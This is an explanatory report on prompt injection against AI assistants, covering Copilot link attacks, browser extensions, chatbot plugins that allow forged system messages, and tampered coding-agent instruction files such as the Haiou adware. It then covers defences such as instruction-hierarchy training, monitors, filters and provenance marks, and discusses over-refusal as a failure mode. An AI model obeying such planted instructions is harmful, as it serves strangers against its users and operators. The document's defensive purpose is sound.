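### Data theft through Copilot links

In 2026, security researchers described three flaws that could let an attacker steal data from Microsoft's Copilot products after a user clicked a crafted link. Microsoft had fixed the earliest by mid-January, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). That flaw didn't affect business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to SecurityWeek's *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data*.

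The next flaw did affect M365 Copilot. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, a notice dated 4 June 2026, lists it as fully mitigated and not exploited. The Next Web connects the notice to a one-click link. On 18 August, Microsoft gave the same status to a flaw in the web version of Copilot. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* connects that flaw to malicious links. Neither fix required users to install anything.

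Microsoft's notices classify both later flaws as information disclosure. A promotional prompt discloses nothing, so fixing these leaks wouldn't necessarily stop one.

### Prompts that users copy

People share prompts for tasks such as writing job applications and planning meals. Someone who copies a long prompt may read only the opening before pasting in the whole text. Microsoft lists copied prompts as a way to plant memory instructions, and warns that they may contain hidden instructions. All the cases it counted used links, though, so its study provides no estimate of how often copied prompts are used this way.

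The user is more likely to spot the addition here than with a button, because they paste the text themselves. Still, most students in the "Madagascar" case missed the hidden instruction in the question they pasted.

Copied prompts are also harder for the assistant to judge than pasted articles. OpenAI wants the assistant to treat pasted material as if the user had quoted it, which works for an article the user wants summarised. But a user who pastes in a prompt wants the assistant to follow it. If the prompt contains 20 instructions for planning a week of meals and one to remember a saucepan company, treating it all as quoted text would mean not following the meal-planning instructions either. The assistant has to guess which instructions the user wouldn't want it to follow, and it could at least reasonably ask about a request to remember something for future conversations.

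*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) warns that a prompt can be the attack, and that careful prompt design offers little defence. Users therefore don't make a copied prompt safe by adding a well-written request of their own.

### Browser extensions

A browser extension is a small program that adds features to a browser. A web-based assistant's chat box is part of a web page, so an extension that can run scripts on that page can read and change what the user types. LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that extensions need no special permissions to do this, and that text they insert into a Google Gemini prompt behaves like any other query.

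ThaiCERT's *Man-in-the-Prompt* (2025), a security notice from Thailand, warned that browser extensions can modify the chat box without the user's knowledge. An extension could in principle add a sentence just before the message is sent, when the user may have no chance to notice it. The assistant would then receive that sentence as part of the user's message.

LayerX, which studies browser security, says 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten. Those figures indicate how many people such an attack could reach, but not how many malicious extensions exist. In LayerX's ChatGPT demonstration, the extension sent a separate query in a background tab. This showed that an extension can use the assistant without the user, but it didn't test adding a suffix to a question the user was asking. Some legitimate extensions also write to the chat box, for example to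 insert saved prompts, so blocking every extension that does this would remove a feature that people chose to install.

*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) describes an extension that offered searches with the AI service Perplexity. It sent each prompt through another server, which recorded the prompt and passed the user on to the genuine Perplexity site. Users got the answer they expected and saw no sign that their prompt had been intercepted. The extension's purpose was to collect prompts, and the researchers don't report that it added any text. But software in that position could also alter prompts, and a user who got a normal answer would be just as unlikely to notice.

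### Apps between the user and the model

Many people use a model through a third-party product, such as a chatbot on a shop's website. The app assembles the model's input, and the user sees only their own message and the reply. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* notes that applications routinely add instructions, tool descriptions and account details before sending a request. Because such additions are normal, even a user who saw the full input would struggle to tell a helpful addition from one planted by an attacker.

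*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 plugins that let website owners install a chatbot. It found the plugins on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. Of 200 sites checked from the August 2024 list, 125 had a working chatbot.

Fifteen of the plugins can collect text from the website so that the chatbot can answer questions about it. They don't separate the owner's product descriptions from text written by strangers, such as customer reviews. About 13% of the online shops the researchers examined had already exposed their chatbots to such text. A reviewer could therefore place a sentence in the model's input when another customer asks about a saucepan, and that customer would see only the answer.

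The plugin determines how much authority that sentence has. Under the instruction hierarchy, the sentence belongs in the tool role, which ranks lowest, but most of the plugins put collected text elsewhere. In the researchers' experiments, planted text got chatbots to perform unrelated tasks, such as writing code, in 25% to 100% of cases when the plugin broke the boundaries between roles, compared with 0% to 25% when the boundaries were intact. The ranges are wide because they cover different models and system prompts, but they suggest that an app can undo much of the benefit of a model's training.

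Eight plugins had a different flaw. They stored the conversation in the visitor's browser and sent it back with each message, without checking whether the visitor had changed it. A visitor could forge earlier messages, including system messages, which made attempts to get unintended behaviour three to eight times as effective. Unlike a suffix, a forged system message has the operator's rank instead of the user's. One of the main arguments for ranking messages by role is that users can't choose their own role, but this is true only if the application protects the role labels.

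Kaya and colleagues reported the problems to the developers, and the most widely used plugin received critical fixes. Many other plugins remained vulnerable when the paper came out.

### Altered instruction files

A coding agent often reads files of standing instructions before it starts work. These instructions apply to every session, and the agent gives them more weight than material it finds while working. Someone who can change such a file can therefore influence the agent without adding anything to the user's message.

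*Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes an example that the security company Check Point reported in November. A package called Haiou offers to jailbreak Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also changes the agent's global instructions so that a common greeting from the user triggers an advertisement for a third-party AI gateway, a service that passes requests on to models. Check Point, which calls this "prompt adware", found no evidence that the gateway was malicious or that Haiou stole company data.

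Haiou has the same commercial purpose as Microsoft's promotional links, but its text enters above the user's message, so it isn't a suffix. A user who checked their greeting would find nothing wrong with it. The package writes the instruction directly into a file that the agent will read, so it doesn't depend on the assistant deciding to save a note. Check Point found signs that the developer had experimented with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Check Point's testing, Claude Code recognised the injected instruction and declined to follow it. An agent can evidently question text in a trusted place, although one company's test doesn't show how reliably.

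The advertisement was easy to notice because it appeared in reply to a greeting. Drimel suggests that the same method could instead bias technical advice towards one supplier, which would be much harder to detect, but doesn't report a case of this.

Some attacks on these files don't rely on the model. Tenable, another security company, found that a worm spreading through software packages rewrote the configuration files of several coding assistants, adding a command that runs the malware whenever the developer starts a session. The computer executes that command whether or not the model would have agreed, so training a model to rank instructions better wouldn't help.

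Product makers don't always regard text from an installed component as an attack. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reproduces several makers' replies to a report about attacks on software agents. OpenClaw, an agent project, closed the report because, under its policy, a skill or plugin is trusted once a trusted operator has installed it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said its reward programme excludes cases where someone asks the AI to run untrusted instructions. The maker of Cline, a coding agent, said it would consider warnings or guardrails.

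OpenClaw's position is defensible for ordinary software, where installing a program means accepting what it does. It is harder to defend when the component contains plain-language instructions that the person never read. People who installed Haiou agreed to a jailbreak and people who clicked a summary button agreed to a summary, but both groups also received advertising.

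## Defences and their limits

A defence against suffixes can change the model's training, the wording or order of the prompt, the checks a second model makes, or the application that passes text to the model. The first three mostly protect the operator's rules. A user whose message contains a sentence someone else wrote depends more on the application, which may be the only part of the system that records where the sentence came from.

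### Training on conflicts

OpenAI released IH-Challenge in March 2026 to train models on conflicts between instructions. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several replies to each task and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three ways this can go wrong. A model may fail because a task is too complicated, even if it correctly identifies which instruction takes priority. A judge model may grade replies wrongly. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as refusing everything.

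To avoid these problems, Guo and colleagues kept the rules simple, such as including a word or writing valid JSON, and had a short program grade every reply. They tested each program on sample replies that should pass and others that should fail, discarded the programs that misgraded them, and reviewed the remaining programs by hand. A separate group of tasks penalises refusals.

Each task has a fixed rule in a higher-ranked message and a blank for the attack. An attacking model without safety guardrails fills the blank with a message, is shown how the model in training replied and whether the reply passed, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The attacking model never changes, but its attacks get harder because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

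This training raised GPT-5 Mini's average robustness, the share of conflicts in which it kept the higher-ranked rule, from 84.1% to 94.1% on 16 sets of tests. The tests included attacks and subjects not in the training data. The score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 for conflicts between a developer's rule and a user's request, but stayed at 0.86 for conflicts between system and developer messages. Results on science and mathematics questions hardly changed. Chat quality fell a little, with the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, dropping from 71% to 66%.

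### Why refusals need their own tasks

In one of the tasks that penalise refusals, the system message contains a secret PIN, and the user wants a made-up four-digit number for testing. The attacking model rewrites the request so that it only appears to ask for the PIN, and a model that refuses fails the task.

Guo and colleagues repeated the training without these tasks, and then also without the tasks that contain a single rule. Higher scores are better in every column:

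| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding needless refusals | Helpfulness in safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without refusal tasks | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |
| Without refusal or single-rule tasks | 92.4% | 89.9% | 75.1% |

Leaving out the refusal tasks raised robustness by 1.6 percentage points and cut helpfulness by 16. Many of the single-rule tasks are bans, such as not revealing a PIN or not using a certain word, which refusing always satisfies. Without tasks that penalize refusal, the model can score well by refusing whenever a request looks suspicious. The last row fits this explanation, since the remaining tasks combine several rules or require a strict output format, and a plain refusal would usually fail them.

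A developer who looked only at robustness would choose the version in the second row. That version would probably handle suffixes worse, because it would more often refuse the egg question too. Even the full set of tasks doesn't test this directly, because the conflict tasks give no credit for also answering a harmless question in the same message.

### Paid attackers

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 remote workers in the United States to attack the models and refine their messages as they went. Each worker attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of rule. The prize for each combination grew by $30 for every worker assigned to it and usually came to $510. The workers who succeeded shared the prize, so each earned more when few people could break the rule.

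| System | Tasks broken | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Total if every attempt had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% | 39% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% | 19% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% | 8% |

Attackers succeeded on only 0.4% of attempts, but with an average of 52 attempts they broke more than one task in nine. The last column, which treats attempts as independent, overstates the total. This is clear in the second row, but in the third row the gap is small enough to come from rounding the per-attempt rate.

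The overstatement arises because some tasks are much easier to break than others. Suppose that 4% of attempts succeed on one task in ten and none succeed on the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.4%. After 52 attempts on each task, an attacker has an 88% chance of breaking the weak one, so the expected share of tasks broken is about 9%, instead of the 19% calculated by applying the average rate to every task. The share is lower because repeated successes on the same task count only once.

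The relevant figure depends on the attacker. A user who wants to remove the thyme rule can keep trying, so the operator should look at the total. A promoter with a sentence behind a button gets about one attempt per visitor, so the per-attempt rate is more relevant. Training cut that rate by nearly three-quarters. Neither figure applies directly to a suffix, because the workers could write the whole user message and didn't have to keep a harmless question in it.

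### More kinds of conflict

In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide tasks into goals, which specify what to do, and constraints, which limit how to do it. They found that IH-Challenge and a similar dataset from NVIDIA contain no conflicts between two goals, so they created 9,544. In one, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. A program can work out both the right reply and the wrong one.

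Chen and colleagues' measure divides a model's performance under conflict by its performance without one. A model that gets 60% of tasks right with a conflict and 80% without scores 75%. On four benchmarks with conflicts unlike those in training, including IH-Benchmark, training on the new examples alone raised the average by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B-it. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than 2 points. In a few cases the measure went above 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict, which they consider a sign of over-defence. They didn't test the models against attackers who adapt.

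These examples teach a model to treat the user's message as text to process according to the operator's instruction. This suits a translation app, but the recipe site's operator wants the assistant to do what the user asks. The small changes on ordinary tasks suggest that the models didn't learn to treat every message this way.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) describes another dataset with rules that a program can check and reports gains of about 20 percentage points when instructions conflict. Guo and colleagues criticise it for using fixed attacks and including more tasks that are difficult even without a conflict.

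### Restating the rules after the user's text

An operator who can't retrain a model can still change the prompt. Firmer wording raised compliance on IH-Benchmark. The operator can also repeat the prompt after the user's message, which contains the benign request and the suffix. The operator's rule then comes last, so the suffix loses any advantage from its position, and a long conversation no longer separates the rule from the reply.

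Guo and colleagues tested four defences on GPT-5 Mini before and after training. They tried repeating the rule, explaining the hierarchy in the system prompt, having a second model rewrite the reply, and having a second model choose the best of four replies. On the original model, repeating the rule and rewriting the reply both improved robustness but slightly reduced general ability. On the trained model, some defences improved robustness a little but reduced general ability more than on the original, and others made both worse.

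A likely reason is that the trained model had fewer failures to fix and more good replies to spoil. Suppose a reminder fixes half of a model's failures but spoils 4% of its good replies. A model with 84.1% robustness would gain about 4.6 percentage points, while one with 94.1% would lose about 0.8. An operator who adds a reminder for one model should therefore retest it after switching to another.

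The repeated text must also be sent in the operator's role. If the application puts it at the end of the user's message, the reminder becomes a suffix, and a user can imitate it. Repeating the thyme rule also doesn't prevent a planted saucepan. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened a suffix's pull on the model's attention, but this requires access to the model's internals, which operators of commercial models usually don't have.

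### Checking the reply

For a rule as exact as the thyme rule, the operator can use a short program that looks for the word in each reply and asks the model to try again if it's missing. Rules about tone or accuracy need a checker that can judge meaning, usually a second model.

The output monitor in IH-Challenge is another copy of the model it checks. It receives the hierarchy's rules, the conversation and the latest reply, and gives a confidence rating from 1 to 5 that the reply follows the hierarchy. A copy may well share the original's weaknesses, but its task is simpler because it only has to judge a finished reply.

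The paid attackers broke 11.7% of tasks without the monitor and 7.1% with it. This difference is less certain than the effect of training. With about 265 tasks for each system, a simple 95% interval for the reduction runs from slightly below zero to 9.5 percentage points, and attackers also made fewer attempts against the monitored system. Guo and colleagues found further evidence for the monitor when they trained an attacking model against a fixed version of the finished defender. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed, but it was lower on all three kinds of task with the monitor.

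In the human test, an attack counted as a failure whenever the monitor flagged the reply. A real product also has to respond to the user. If it only withholds the flagged reply, a user who asked how long to boil an egg gets no answer. The test also doesn't measure how often the monitor would flag good replies.

The monitor also applies the hierarchy's tie-break, so it should approve a limerick about trains instead of the pasta recipe if the limerick contains the operator's word. It should also approve a recipe that recommends a stranger's saucepan.

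### Filters and their false alarms

An input filter screens a message before it reaches the model. A filter without access to the operator's rules can't recognise every override, but it can look for wording common in attacks.

On one set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured false-alarm rates from 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 to 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool. Even rates this low matter when attacks are rare. Suppose a site receives 100,000 messages a day, and 100 of them contain a hostile suffix. A filter that catches 90% of the attacks and flags 1% of the other messages would raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

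A filter that rejects few harmless prompts may also miss more attacks. In tests for *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while two other filters rejected one and three, but Llama Guard also stopped more attacks.

False alarms are more common when a harmless message contains words that often appear in attacks. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the filter Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Another filter, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none, so the problem can be avoided. However, according to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the creators of these test prompts warned that the prompts may understate false alarms on realistic messages.

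A detector that works well on one kind of text can fail on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of harmless tool outputs on two benchmarks. On the first benchmark, it would have stopped 69.1% of tasks, because a single false alarm is enough to stop a task that needs several tool outputs. The flagged outputs contained no instructions. Other detectors flagged less than 1% of the same material.

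Retraining a filter on the attacks it missed can make it flag too much harmless content. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a detector retrained on pages whose pop-ups contained malicious instructions. The attacks had succeeded 91.5% of the time on one web agent and 87.0% on another, and the retrained detector stopped them all. But its false alarm rate on pop-ups with legitimate notices rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on the first agent and 76.7% on the second, perhaps because it had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

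A narrow filter can avoid some false positives. Microsoft suggests that security teams search emails and chat messages for links to AI assistants whose pre-filled prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "citation". There is seldom a good reason for the prompt behind a "Summarize" button to include an instruction to remember something. But if the same word list were applied to everything people type, it would flag students' ordinary requests for help with citations.

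Blocking a flagged message also blocks the harmless question in it. Removing only the suffix would be better for the user, but the filter would have to find where the suffix starts and might delete text the user wanted. When the classification is uncertain, the product can show the user the suspicious sentence and let them confirm whether they meant to include it.

### Safeguards in the product

Defences based on roles can't distinguish a stranger's suffix in the user's message from the user's own words. If a suffix tells the model to recommend a particular saucepan, a model that follows the role hierarchy perfectly will still do so if the operator's rules allow it. The product therefore has to help the user notice the suffix or limit what the suffix can do.

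When a link pre-fills a prompt, the product can detect that the text came from a link. It could put the text in the chat box, label it as supplied by a website, and wait for the user to press send. The user could then see that the prompt behind a "Summarize" button also included an instruction to remember a company. This should work reasonably well for a prompt of one or two sentences. Many people would send a long prompt without reading to the end, so the product could highlight any request that affects later conversations.

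Microsoft advises users to hover over links before clicking, look for phrases such as "from now on" in prompts they copy, and check what their assistant has stored. But it also says that users who suspected manipulation "wouldn't know how to check or fix it", which suggests that advice alone isn't enough.

One of Microsoft's safeguards for Copilot lets users see and control stored memories. But to delete a bad note, the user has to go looking for it, perhaps weeks after the click that created it. Asking for confirmation before the assistant saves a note would catch the problem earlier, while the user still remembers which button they pressed. The question should quote the exact note, because a user who sees only "Save this preference?" wouldn't know that the note concerns a saucepan company.

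The product should enforce this confirmation itself instead of relying on the model to ask. Even if the model then misreads the suffix completely, the note won't be saved without the user's agreement. People get used to clicking yes, so the safeguard will work best if the assistant rarely saves notes. Confirmation also doesn't prevent a recommendation in the current reply, which doesn't depend on memory.

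### What marking the origin of text could add

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence about where text came from. Claimed provenance is the origin stated in the text. Role-based provenance is the text's position in the conversation format. Authenticated provenance is an origin established by something outside the text.

They argue that if the same text could come from either of two sources, a model that receives only the text can't tell for certain which one wrote it. Their example is a tool and a user, but the argument also covers a user and a stranger. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate for guessing the author is

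½ (1 − *d*),

where *d* is the total variation distance between the texts the two sources produce. It is 0 when they produce the same texts equally often and 1 when their texts never overlap. A stranger who imitates users perfectly brings *d* down to 0, and the best guess is then no better than a coin toss. Any extra trust the model gives to text that sounds like the user's also goes to the stranger.

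A cryptographic tag can help show where text came from. Software that holds a secret key computes the tag, a short code, from the text, and a checker outside the conversation verifies it. A writer without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid tag. But the tag only proves that the text passed through software with the key. If a chat box tagged everything in it as the user's, it would also tag a sentence that a browser extension had inserted. The software therefore has to record the source of each piece of text before that text enters the message.

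Some products have begun to keep such records. Willison noted in June 2026 that Claude's apps turn a large paste into a file attachment. In September, Claude Code's VS Code chat box began marking longer pastes so that the model can distinguish them from typed text. On 4 November, Anthropic (2026) changed Claude Code so that text attached to a prompt by an add-on stays in the user's turn instead of being sent as a system message. This text no longer gets the operator's rank, but it now shares a role with what the user typed.

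Models need markers around pasted text because they are poor at finding its boundaries on their own. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 texts to edit. After each pasted text, the user added a remark that didn't belong in it, such as one about having slept badly. Every model worked the remark into some of the edited texts, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Putting a blank line before the remark didn't significantly help any of the models, but markers around the pasted text helped 19 of the 20.

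| Model | No markers | Markers | Markers and an instruction to leave out text outside them | No markers, with a remark that suits the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% |

When the instruction was added to the markers, 16 of the 50 Python programs that Opus edited had invalid syntax, compared with none with the markers alone. In half of the invalid programs, Opus had copied the marker lines into the code.

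The experiment shows that models are bad at separating two sources in one message, which they would have to do to treat a pasted suffix differently from a typed request. It doesn't measure whether models obey a third party, because these remarks came from the user and asked for nothing. The last column suggests that subtle suffixes would be especially hard to separate, since models had much more trouble with remarks that suited the surrounding text.

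Marking pasted text also has gaps. Claude Code's rule covers pastes of more than 800 characters or two line breaks. Panthi and colleagues calculate that a length threshold like this would leave 100 of their 300 texts unmarked. Text that reaches a model through an API or by dictation has no record of pasting. If a user copies a whole prompt that includes a suffix, one pair of markers surrounds both the benign request and the suffix.

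Models may also give role labels too little weight. Ye and colleagues measured how strongly a model's internal activity identified passages of its own reasoning as reasoning. The score was 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled all the text as the user's, so the labels made almost no difference.

Developers can build stronger marks into the model. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two methods. One adds a learned signal to every token to indicate its rank, and the other rotates the vectors of tokens that contain data. Panthi and colleagues cite earlier research in which marking a whole text worked better than marking only its start and end. These marks still depend on the application to identify the source of the text correctly. If the application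 treats everything in the chat box as the user's, every token of a stranger's suffix gets the user's mark.

Even if an assistant knew exactly where each piece of text came from, it couldn't decide from that alone whether to follow the text, because a user who copies a prompt wants the assistant to obey it. A product could therefore let text marked as copied shape the current answer, but ask the user before the assistant acts on that text to change its memory, send a message or spend money. For example, if a copied meal-planning prompt also asked the assistant to remember a saucepan company, the assistant would write the meal plan but check with the user before saving the company to memory. This wouldn't prevent the prompt from adding a saucepan recommendation to the meal plan itself.
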